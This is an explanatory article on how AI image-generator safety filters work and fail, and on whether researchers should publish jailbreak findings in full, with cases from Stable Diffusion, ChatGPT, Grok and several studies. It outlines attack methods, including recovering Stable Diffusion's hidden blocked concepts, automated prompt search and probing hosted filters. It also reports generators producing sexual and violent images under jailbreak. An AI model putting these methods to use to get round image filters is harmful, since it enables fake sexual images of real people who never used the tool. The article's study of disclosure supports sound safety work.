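# Publishing and Disclosing Safety-Filter Failures in AI Image Generators

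## Image filters, jailbreaks and the ways of disclosing them

An AI image generator, such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion or the image tool in ChatGPT, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week for that company's products alone. Companies that run commercial generators prohibit most sexual, gory and hateful pictures, many of which are called NSFW ("not safe for work"), and enforce the ban with automatic filters.

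Researchers look for ways that image filters fail. When they find one, they have to decide whom to tell, how much of the method to publish and whether to show the images. Publication can push a company to act and lets other people check the finding, but it can also show someone how to make a fake nude of a classmate. Software security researchers have faced a similar choice for decades, and most of the vocabulary for disclosure comes from them.

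### One request, several filters

A request for an image, such as a medieval battlefield with wounded soldiers, first goes through a prompt filter, which checks the user's text before any image is made. The simplest filters use a list of banned words. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes a subtler kind, which converts the text into numbers representing its meaning and measures how close they are to those of known sensitive material. Newer products use a language model at this stage. In DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI generator that Villa and colleagues studied from the outside, the language model rewrites the prompt into a fuller description, softens harmful requests, and refuses some outright. Language models don't always respond the same way to the same text, so an identical prompt can pass one day and fail the next.

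If the battlefield request reaches the image model, the model's training is another safeguard. OpenAI removes some explicit material from the training data, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A company can also train the system to answer a prohibited request with a milder picture. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested two modes of the same product with prompts written to elicit forbidden images. The ordinary mode drew a violating picture 685 times in 3,112 (22%). The "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into safe ones, drew one 464 times in 6,944 (6.7%).

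The last filter is the image classifier, a model that scores the finished picture and blocks it if it appears to be prohibited. Because it checks the picture itself, it can stop one whose prompt looked innocent. Coverage varies a good deal between products; the filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion, for instance, checked mainly for sexual content. In the Images 2.0 test, the image check on its own caught 598 of the 685 violating pictures. The prompt check on its own would have caught 529, including 60 that the image check missed, and 27 got past both.

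### The threshold

A conventional image classifier has one component that extracts features from the picture and a smaller one that uses them to classify it as safe or unsafe (Qu, Shen and colleagues, *UnsafeBench*, 2024). The classifier normally produces a score first, and somebody has to choose the score at which blocking starts. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers returns both a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). The meaning of a score is not obvious. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer asked whether a sexual-content score of 50% meant "basically pornography or a woman in a short skirt".

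Choosing a threshold is difficult because the scores of harmless and prohibited pictures overlap. A museum-style battle painting may score 0.6 for gore while a gruesome picture in an odd style scores 0.4, and no threshold classifies both correctly. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 finished images, of which 100 are prohibited.

| Block at a score of | Prohibited images missed (of 100) | Harmless images blocked (of 900) |
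|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 30 | 9 |
| 0.5 or more | 12 | 45 |
| 0.2 or more | 3 | 180 |

Moving the threshold only reduces one type of error by increasing the other. The company needs a better classifier to reduce both. The tradeoff also looks worse in ordinary use than in a test, because most people ask for harmless things. If 1,000 of a million images are prohibited, a classifier with the middle row's error rates would stop 880 of those and block almost 50,000 harmless ones.

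Adding a filter involves the same kind of trade-off. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a test of its 2025 generator on conversations from outside red-teamers, first with only prompt and image blocking and then with the chat model's refusals as well. The extra layer cut violating output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised refusals of permitted requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. So when a researcher shows that a filter misses things, the company may have known it would, and may have accepted the misses to keep the product usable.

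Some apparent misses are disagreements about the rule. *UnsafeBench* had three of its researchers label nearly 13,000 pictures as safe, unsafe or unclassifiable, using the same written definitions. Their agreement was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers it tested did better on some categories than others. On a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, they averaged close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. These scores are for 2024 systems and are out of date, but the unevenness is a reason to distrust any single figure for "the filter". From here on, a classifier failure means a prohibited image that the classifier lets through, unless the text says otherwise.

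### Jailbreaks and how people count them

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before abusers do. A jailbreak is an input that makes a deployed model produce what its maker prohibits. Red-teamers often summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a prohibited image. One problem is that this rate depends on what they count as an attempt.

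If a generator draws three images for each of 100 prompts and 45 of the 300 images are prohibited, the attack success rate per image is 15%. The same generator can have a higher rate per prompt, where a prompt counts as successful if at least one of its three images is prohibited. The per-prompt rate is 45% if the 45 images came from 45 different prompts, but still 15% if they came from 15 prompts that worked every time. If every prompt has the same 15% chance on each try, the expected per-prompt rate is 1 − (1 − 0.15)³, or about 39%.

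The gap grows with more tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study of chatbot jailbreaks that had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 responses per request with its own method and scored the most promising one, but allowed the rival a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The same researchers sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Their work concerns text, but the same arithmetic applies to any image generator that gives a different picture each time.

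The denominator matters just as much. OpenAI's 27 undetected pictures are 3.9% of the violating images and 0.9% of everything generated in the test. In thinking mode, 58 pictures went undetected, which is 12.5% of the violating images but only 0.8% of everything generated. Thinking mode is therefore marginally safer as a share of all images, although its filters miss about three times as large a share of the violating ones. Both rates are valid. The first measures how often an attacker succeeds and the second how well the filters work, but a headline seldom makes clear which it is reporting.

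The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for a single try: the expected measured rate equals the judge's hit rate times the true rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the share of outputs that are not prohibited. In their example, two systems both fail exactly half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed failures for the first system and mostly false alarms for the second. Image studies that use an automatic classifier as the judge are open to the same distortion. Success rates are nearly meaningless as comparisons unless the judge, denominator and number of tries are reported, though one verified prohibited image still proves that the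 failure exists.

### Seven levels of detail

A researcher with a finding can publish more or less of it. The possible contents fall into seven levels:

1. That a failure exists: a named product let prohibited images through on a certain date.
2. The rate at which it happens.
3. The content category, such as sexual, violent or hateful images.
4. The general kind of attack, for instance that the filters are weaker in some languages than in others.
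5. The algorithm or code that produces the attack.
6. Working prompts, which a reader could paste in.
7. The images that came out.

Software has a precedent for stopping at level 1. In 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, began making an announcement within about a week of each report. The announcement names the vendor and product and says when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), introducing the scheme, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers".

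A company's own safety report typically contains disclosures at levels 2 and 3. OpenAI reported that 1.09% of adversarial prompts produced an unsafe picture in the stronger-performing of its two Images 2.5 models, with category rates ranging from zero for extremism to 2.86% for depictions of wrongdoing. Such numbers are useful to outsiders even without the method. In November 2026 OpenAI published test results for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that other organisations can use the results to set thresholds and decide when a human should review an image. The results also showed that the main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3%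 for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues think fear of criticism and liability keeps other developers from publishing comparable figures.

From level 4 upward, readers learn something about how to repeat the attack, and at level 6 they need no skill to do it. The levels are not strictly ordered by danger. A picture at level 7 can humiliate the person it depicts or distress the people who see it, but nobody can learn from it how to beat a filter. A researcher may sensibly print a blurred image and withhold the prompt behind it. Partial publication means publishing a finding while withholding some of these parts. Withheld parts still circulate. Villa and colleagues built their test set partly from prompts printed in earlier attack papers and partly from data they got by writing to the researchers.

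### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and silence

Full disclosure means publishing a finding with all its details, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company first and publishes after an agreed or announced delay, called the embargo. Under non-disclosure, the researcher tells either no one or only the company.

Software researchers argued over these options through the 1990s and 2000s. Many had reported flaws privately and watched vendors ignore them. Some began posting full details, often with working attack code, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They reasoned that criminals might well know of the flaws already and that vendors would act only if embarrassed. Vendors replied that these posts showed every attacker how to exploit a flaw before users had a patch to install.

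The fixed deadline developed as a compromise. Google Project Zero (2019) warned vendors in each report that the details would become public after 90 days if no fix had arrived. The team published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when the time ran out. After the dispute that followed, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) recounts. Five years into the policy, Willis said that vendors were fixing 97.7% of reported flaws within the 90 days (quoted in TechRadar's *Google Project Zero changes rules on revealing cyberattacks*). That is the team's own count and has no comparison group, but it is at least consistent with the idea that deadlines work.

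Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. She argues that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner, so an embargo doesn't keep them secret for as long as it used to. Project Zero may still make rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Three days later Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shortened its own 90-day window for software flaws to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

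Software disclosure practices fit image-filter failures imperfectly. They rest on the assumption that the people in danger are mostly the product's users, who can install a patch or switch the product off once they hear about the flaw. Villa and colleagues consider an attacker who uses the generator to harm "uninvolved third parties" through disinformation or harassment. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual picture may never have used the generator. She can't protect herself by installing a patch after a public warning, and she has no say in how long the embargo lasts.

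A software bug usually sits in a particular piece of code, which a programmer can change before running the attack again to see whether it still works, but a filter failure is a statistical tendency. If a prompt used to succeed one time in five, it will fail three times in a row about half the time even if nothing has been fixed, so a few blocked attempts after the company's reply prove very little. Silvanovich writes that deciding whether a bug is fixed has "always been challenging", especially with code that vendors do not ship to users or make public, and hosted image generators run on such code. Even the company can have trouble telling whether its filters have improved. Between Images 2.0 and the better of the 2.5 models, the share of unsafe pictures that would have reached the user fell from 1.64% to 1.09% on OpenAI's own fixed set of test prompts, but the difference was not statistically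 significant.

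## The case for publishing filter failures in full

The arguments for full disclosure come mostly from cryptography and software security. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) first made the case for it in image generation.

### Why publish everything

One of the six rules August Kerckhoffs drew up for military ciphers in 1883 was that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that a cipher's security must lie in its keys alone and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Users can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked design may take years. Petitcolas also argues that every secret in any security system is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to change. NIST,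 the US standards agency, similarly advises that server security "should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components" (quoted in Harbeck and Young).

Supporters of full publication argue that a filter that relies on keeping its gaps secret doesn't stop people who have already found them, and that secrecy slows repair. Bellovin and Bush, two internet engineers, point out that open analysis of ciphers repeatedly exposed weaknesses the inventors had missed, and that better ciphers followed.

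The analogy with ciphers is weaker than it looks, though. Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system, which doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. A well-designed cipher also stays safe after publication because the attacker still lacks the key, but an image classifier has no key. Someone with a complete copy can search for pictures that it scores wrongly, and some exist at every usable threshold. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, says that obscurity "actually works in many cases" but that vendors shouldn't make it their main protection. That seems about right for image filters. Secrecy can delay attackers, but a company would be unwise to count on the delay lasting any particular length of time.

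Even if Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't apply, publishing helps developers who build products on somebody else's generator and inherit its filter. If the maker of a children's drawing app wrongly believes that the filter blocks gore, they will release the app without adding a second filter. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, a developer complained that users were making "borderline explicit content" with Google's hosted image model despite strict filter settings. One complaint can't establish a flaw, but with a public list of known failures, the developer could at least have checked whether to expect this.

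Scientists need to see the prompts behind an attack success rate to tell whether the research team picked easy ones. Other teams can also use the prompts to rerun the test, compare two filters on the same material, or check whether a repair worked.

Supporters also expect publicity to make companies act. A company can ignore a private report without consequence, but customers and journalists can try a published example themselves. Software researchers set disclosure deadlines for the same reason, though how well this works on image companies is an empirical question. Finally, a company that calls its own filter safe is judging its own work. Outsiders can contradict it only by producing failures, and the public can believe them only if someone else can reproduce those failures.

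These reasons justify publishing different amounts of detail. The app developer needs to know which categories the filter misses and how often. A journalist may need one convincing example. Only replication clearly requires the prompts or the code, so a person could accept all five reasons and still doubt that every finding should be published in full.

### The hidden list in Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 as an open model, which anyone could download and run. It went to researchers first and to the public 12 days later. Rando and colleagues found from the code's history that the developers added the safety filter only three days before the public release.

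The filter relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into vectors, or long lists of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP so that a picture and a matching caption get similar vectors. The filter computed a vector of 768 numbers for each finished image and compared it with 17 stored vectors, each of which represented a word or phrase for something to block. The measure was cosine similarity:

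cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The filter compared each image's vector with the vectors for 17 concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If an image's similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black picture instead. Three more vectors represented "special care" concepts, and if an image resembled one of them, the filter slightly lowered the thresholds for the other 17.

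The developers published the filter's code and vectors but not the words the vectors encoded. A developer reading the code could therefore see exactly how the filter made its decisions, but not what it was meant to detect.

Rando and colleagues recovered the words much as an intruder guesses passwords from a stolen file of scrambled ones. They ran a long list of candidate words through the same CLIP model and looked for matching vectors. The computation took about a minute on a processor that rents for less than a dollar, and it gave exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts and close guesses for the other two. After the paper came out, someone pointed the team to a plain-text list in an obscure online repository belonging to LAION, a group that compiles image datasets. The list confirmed the 15 matches and supplied the two missing entries. Stable Diffusion's developers hadn't mentioned this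 list when a user asked them what the hidden concepts were.

All 17 blocked concepts concerned sex or nudity. The filter never checked for violence or gore, and the researchers easily generated both. The three special-care concepts referred to children, but they only tightened the check for sexual content, so they did not stop violent pictures of children. The filter also missed some of the sexual images it was supposed to catch, including about half of those generated from one prompt.

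The filter also blocked harmless images. When the researchers asked for swimming-pool pictures of Donald Trump, it blocked 8 of 15, but it blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz. CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to one of the blocked concepts, an association that few people would have thought to look for.

The finding about missing categories is better supported than the rates. It follows from the recovered list, which anyone with the code could check. The rates come from a few illustrative requests, and Rando and colleagues say they did not evaluate the filter exhaustively. Their 50% figure is an example of a failure and shouldn't be read as the filter's general miss rate.

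The team published nearly everything it had. The paper contains the recovered concepts with their thresholds, an outline of the filter's algorithm, a general way to weaken the filter, working prompts, and links to the explicit images those prompts produced, which are behind a warning. The researchers also put a tool online that let anyone run a picture through the filter and see which concepts the picture matched, and they invited others to look for more failures.

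Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and with the people who had built the model into the software of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. The paper mentions no embargo. The developers acknowledged that the filter was "far from perfect" and said they had hidden its list of blocked concepts to spare users from explicit content. Rando and colleagues called this a valid point but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. Developers who relied on the filter could not judge its risks or see that they needed a second one, and the public could not tell whether the filter was also censoring things it shouldn't.

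The researchers have the stronger argument. The developers were concerned about who would read some crude words, and putting the words in a separate file with a warning would have addressed that. Hiding them delayed a determined person by a minute or so at most, and it left ordinary developers unaware of a large gap in the filter.

Rando and colleagues wanted companies to document their filters openly and keep a public, regularly updated register of known failures. Their model was CVE, the public catalogue that gives each software flaw a standard number and a short description. They also asked every team that deploys a popular model to adopt a formal security policy and name a contact for people reporting problems. They favoured releasing models in stages, and thought that removing sexual material from the training data would probably do more than any filter on the output. A register of failures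 would not need to include working prompts, since an entry reading "does not check for violence" would have been enough to warn the maker of the drawing app.

Full disclosure was also unusually easy to justify for Stable Diffusion. Someone running the model at home could delete the filter from the code, so prompts that bypassed it were of little use to them. The prompts were more useful to someone using another company's app, who could not remove the filter. The most valuable finding, that the filter did not check for violence, would have helped developers just as much if it had been published without any prompts.

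### When the company hosts the filter

The case for full publication is different for Midjourney and ChatGPT because their filters stay on company servers. Outsiders can't download the vectors or read the thresholds, and the companies can change either without telling anyone.

A hosted filter's secrets are harder to steal. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire examines when this kind of secrecy helps, and asks how the computer expert's rule that there is no security through obscurity and the military's "loose lips sink ships" can both be right. One factor in his model is how much an attacker learns from each attack, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains. Secrecy lasts longer when the attacker learns little from each attempt.

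Attackers can learn quite a lot about an image generator's filters by using it. Each request takes little effort and returns a picture or a refusal, and the user can adjust the wording and try again. Villa and colleagues worked out much of DALL·E 3's filtering from the outside in this way. But the company can make probing less rewarding by giving the same refusal whichever filter acted and by closing accounts that keep trying. OpenAI, for example, reports that it suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern of attempts at biological misuse.

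Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 of an attacker's prompts works and that the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or roughly 10%. A reader who copies a working prompt from a paper does not have to search for one. Publishing prompts therefore helps attackers more on a hosted product than it did for Stable Diffusion, where they could search unmonitored on their own machines.

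On the other hand, the operator of a hosted service can respond faster, blocking a published prompt for every user the same day, whereas Stability AI could not recall the copies of its model that people had downloaded. By Petitcolas's standard, a hosted threshold is a fairly good secret because it is easy to replace. But if the classifier has never learned to recognise some kind of violent picture, blocking one prompt will not correct that, and a lasting repair may require new training data.

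The company's freedom to change the filter also makes replication harder. Anyone can still run the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion and repeat the test exactly. But if a prompt for a hosted product stops working a month after publication, the company may have fixed the problem, or the researcher may have been wrong or lucky. Besides the prompts, readers need the date, the product version, the number of tries and some record of the output. Even then, they may be able to check only the record, because the product the researcher tested no longer exists.

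Outside checking is a stronger reason to publish when the product is hosted. Rando and colleagues could inspect the contents of the filter they studied and prove that it did not screen for violence. Outsiders can only test how a hosted product behaves, so their tests are the only independent evidence about its filter. A company could keep the prompts from the public by showing them only to a few testers it chose, but the public would then have to trust that choice.

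These arguments support publishing the existence, rate and category of a hosted filter's failures, and probably the general kind of request that causes them. The case for printing working prompts is weaker than it was for Stable Diffusion, because they help an attacker more and lose some of their scientific value each time the company updates the product.

### What companies publish themselves

Outsiders would have less reason to publish filter failures if companies reported their own in useful detail. OpenAI now reports a fair amount. For the Images 2.0 test in April 2026, an automated grader judged each picture ten times and the company used the consensus. The filters missed a larger share of violating pictures in thinking mode than in ordinary mode. Much of the difference came from the prompt check, which on its own would have caught 47.8% of violating pictures in thinking mode and 77.2%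 in ordinary mode. But OpenAI didn't break down the results by type of content, so an app developer couldn't tell whether the misses were mostly nudity or mostly gore.

The Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, adds that breakdown. It covers two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as the baseline. The table shows the percentage of OpenAI's adversarial prompts that led to an unsafe picture the user would have seen.

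| Category | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Violence and gore | 1.93 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Hate | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Extremism | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-harm | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Political | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Abuse | 2.54 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45 | 2.86 | 3.27 |
| Other | 2.08 | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| All prompts | 1.64 | 1.09 | 1.41 |

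Some of these improvements may come from only a few pictures. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts each category had, but the percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193, which would make the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% a change from four pictures to one. The extremism figures are consistent with a set as small as 39, where the whole improvement would be a single picture. A filter that lets nothing through in 39 tries could still have a true failure rate as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown to users is statistically significant, and that the automated labels may contain errors.

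The two cards also show why outsiders ask for prompts. In the April test, 0.9% of the pictures from Images 2.0 in ordinary mode violated policy and went undetected. In September the figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%. OpenAI may have written harder prompts or changed the grader, or the product may have changed. The September card has no explanation for the increase, and without the prompts, nobody outside the company can rerun either test to find out.

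The April results reach only level 2 of the seven, the rate, and the September results reach level 3, the category. Neither card describes the kinds of request that got through or includes the test prompts or pictures. Both also omit how often the filters block permitted pictures, a rate OpenAI had published for its 2025 generator. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether OpenAI reduced misses just by lowering the threshold for blocking.

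Google's documents for comparable products contain far less about safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) compares the quality of the model's pictures with that of eight other models on 13 measures and gives a margin of error for every score. Its safety section lists the kinds of testing Google carried out and the content it prohibits, but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), which covers a more capable model, also gives no safety results and refers readers to the document for the underlying language model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. The safety table in that document covers the model's text answers and reports only changes from an earlier version, such as −3.1% on one automated test. Readers can't use that table to work out what share of prohibited pictures the image model lets through.

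Among the older documents, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) has 16 quality benchmarks but no figures for image safety. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the generator's performance in safety evaluations during development was "similar to or better than" its predecessor's, but gives no rate for either.

Google publishes much more about ShieldGemma 2, an open image classifier that developers can run themselves. The *ShieldGemma model card* gives the exact wording of the policies the classifier enforces, along with results for three types of content, on about 500 test images each. On a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 88.6 for sexual content, 93.7 for dangerous content and 85.0 for violence. This is close to the documentation that Rando and colleagues found missing from Stable Diffusion.

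Security concerns don't easily explain why less is published about the hosted generators, because a miss rate for violent pictures doesn't teach anyone how to make one. Companies also keep secrets for competitive reasons, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates from security reasons. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that developers fear criticism and liability. Either motive would explain the pattern at Google. Developers choosing a classifier want to see its scores, so publishing them helps ShieldGemma find users. A table of prohibited pictures that got through a hosted generator's filters would mainly draw complaints from customers and reporters.

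## The case for withholding attack methods

Researchers who withhold their attack methods usually still publish how often the filter failed, but leave out the prompt or code that would let a reader repeat the attack. The strongest version of their argument assumes that the failure mostly harms people who appear in the images, who have no patch to install; that reusing a working prompt takes no skill; that a gap in a filter may stay open for months; and that the company can close the gap without the public learning the method. If all of this is true, abusers can use a published method the same day, while most other readers don't need it.

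### Prompts, algorithms and failure rates

The premise about who is harmed is strongest for sexual fakes, where scientists and app developers benefit from a published prompt while the woman in the picture bears the risk. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) advises victims to ask platforms to take a fake down or to contact a specialist service, but neither step stops anyone from making it. The premise is weaker for pictures of invented people, though a method that works on them may also work on real people. Peter Garraghan, founder of the British security firm Mindgard, thinks a jailbreak his firm used on the chatbot Grok could be adapted to a real person's likeness, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*.

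The premise about skill clearly holds for a prompt, which anyone with an account can paste in, but an algorithm takes more work to use. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically searches for prompts that get past commercial image filters. Each search could use up to 2,500 image requests, plus another 1,500 to exploit what it found. Someone who wanted to repeat this would have to set up the software, pay for the requests and keep the company from closing the account. Language models can help with the setup, so the barrier is probably lower than it was a few years ago. A published failure rate does not give an abuser a prompt or an algorithm to use.

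Gaps can stay open after they are reported. Mindgard used a jailbreak to get violent and sexual pictures from ChatGPT, reported it to OpenAI in May 2026, and received only an automated reply. Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of a June BBC article, reports that OpenAI took further action after the BBC got in touch, but that the prompt still produced concerning pictures after more small changes. OpenAI also said it had fixed an earlier method for making nude fakes of real people, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture made another way. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a similar delay, though a site that still hosts old pictures may no longer make new ones.

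In Mindgard's two cases, the weakness remained after the original prompt stopped working. Kharlapenko and colleagues also observe that companies often block handwritten prompts that used to work, so a published prompt may soon become useless. An algorithm is harder to use than a published prompt, but it can keep producing new prompts after the company blocks the old ones.

The last premise, that a company can make the repair privately, is sound for a hosted product, because only OpenAI needs the method to fix its filter. But someone has to tell the company, and telling one company may not be enough. Mindgard's jailbreak worked on both ChatGPT and Grok, so a report to OpenAI alone would have left Grok's filter unchanged. A prompt that OpenAI has blocked may still work on a competitor's product, which is a reason to keep withholding it.

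The argument for withholding is therefore strong for working prompts, at least while any major product remains vulnerable. For an algorithm, its strength depends on how much skill and money the attack takes, and it barely applies to failure rates.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a framework for judging whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Two of their factors are whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it elsewhere, and whether they can use it. Publication therefore helps only attackers who have enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to make it themselves. Publishing working code enlarges this group, and publishing a prompt that gets past an image generator's filter enlarges it to almost anyone with an account.

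The other two factors concern the defenders. Publication helps them if they can find an effective solution and that solution reaches the people or systems that need it. The table applies all four factors to a typical software bug and to a failure in a hosted image filter.

| Factor | Ordinary software bug | Image-filter failure |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Skilled ones often would. They look for the same bugs, and can sometimes work backwards from a patch. | Persistent users may find a similar prompt by trial and error. Casual abusers often won't try. |
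| Can they use it? | Only with some skill, unless the researcher publishes working attack code. | Anyone can use a prompt. An algorithm takes some programming and many requests. |
| Can defenders find a solution? | Usually. A programmer changes the faulty code and reruns the attack. | They can block one prompt easily. A general weakness may require retraining, or a stricter filter that blocks more harmless pictures. |
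| Does the solution spread? | Yes, but slowly, because many users put off installing patches. | It reaches every user of that product at once. It doesn't reach other companies' products or pictures that already exist. |

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing software bugs often helps defenders more than attackers. They warn that people debating publication in AI have borrowed this conclusion from computer security without good grounds for assuming it applies to AI.

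The case for withholding is stronger for hosted filters, because users have no fix to install and publishing an attack therefore protects fewer people directly. Publication could still alert other companies with the same weakness, but they have no standard channel for such warnings. OpenAI publishes entries in the CVE catalogue for bugs that outsiders find in its products, but it excludes jailbreaks.

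The case for withholding is weakest in the top row, because an abuser who can use an open model with its filter deleted doesn't strictly need a prompt for ChatGPT. How much this weakens the case depends on the abuser. Someone running a business in fake nudes will install the open model, but a teenager angry with a classmate may not bother, and a prompt that works in an app already on their phone would make the abuse much easier.

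Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks scores some of the same considerations. Its "discoverability" score is highest if the technique is already public and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, so publishing a method can raise its severity rating even though the model hasn't changed. A separate score measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and if that is zero, the whole rating is zero. Anyone writing an equivalent scale for images would have to decide whether unfiltered open models count as existing tools. If those models counted, many jailbreaks for nudity would be rated zero, which seems wrong because a phone app is much easier to use than an open model.

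Shevlane and Dafoe's framework has no units or weights, so two people can fill in the same table and disagree about the overall result. But my-side reasoning is less likely to go unnoticed in it than in a general appeal to openness or safety, because each person has to say which attackers and defenders they have in mind.

### The bird flu papers

Shevlane and Dafoe urged AI researchers to look beyond computer security for precedents, and biologists had already argued over withholding methods when far more was at stake. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. A US biosecurity advisory board reviewed the two papers before publication. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*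 explains that the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details others would need to repeat the experiments, mainly because it thought the benefits to science and public health didn't justify the risk of misuse. Certain authorised researchers were still to get the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

The advice lasted about three months. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that in March 2012 the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing an updated version of one paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend the same for a revised version of the other. The reversal suggests that experts can find it hard to publish a finding while withholding the method, even for a possible pandemic virus. It doesn't prove that the original advice was wrong, because the manuscripts had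 changed.

The dispute had a more lasting effect on which experiments the US government would fund. Epstein describes a 2013 framework that required officials to review certain H5N1 proposals before funding them. One condition of funding was that the researchers expected to share their results broadly. Officials now made the main decision before the experiment, when there was no method yet to withhold.

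A few weeks of secrecy may give OpenAI enough time to fix an image filter by changing a server. Withholding influenza research lacked this advantage because nobody could fix the virus that way.

### Who withholds, and on what terms

Kharlapenko and colleagues, of the AI safety company White Circle, withhold their successful prompts, the strategies their software discovered and the unsafe pictures. They plan to release the search software, a local test system and the criteria it uses to judge nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They also withhold the criteria for hate and suicide, which they consider easier to misuse. They say they coordinate with the affected companies before publication.

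That division is open to question. The planned release includes the criteria for nudity, the category in which a fake can most directly hurt a real person. But someone would still have to run an expensive search to get working prompts from it, and the researchers seem to rely on that cost as their main protection.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), another study of image filters, has a similar arrangement. Its core code will be available under a research-only licence. Verified researchers can request the source prompts, and scripts aimed at commercial services are also available only on request. The paper's figures still show some altered prompts beside blurred pictures, so readers get part of what the policy withholds.

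*PAST2HARM* (2026), by contrast, released every jailbreak prompt but withheld most of the pictures on the grounds that many were too harmful to distribute. This protects viewers, but abusers can reuse the prompts.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a study of chatbots, withholds its exact prompts because they could give abusers "operational uplift" without a matching research benefit. Owiredu-Ashley also did not notify any of the three companies involved, reasoning that the general techniques were already well known. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because if the exact wording adds enough to be dangerous, the companies could have used it too, and withholding it from them leaves the weaknesses unfixed.

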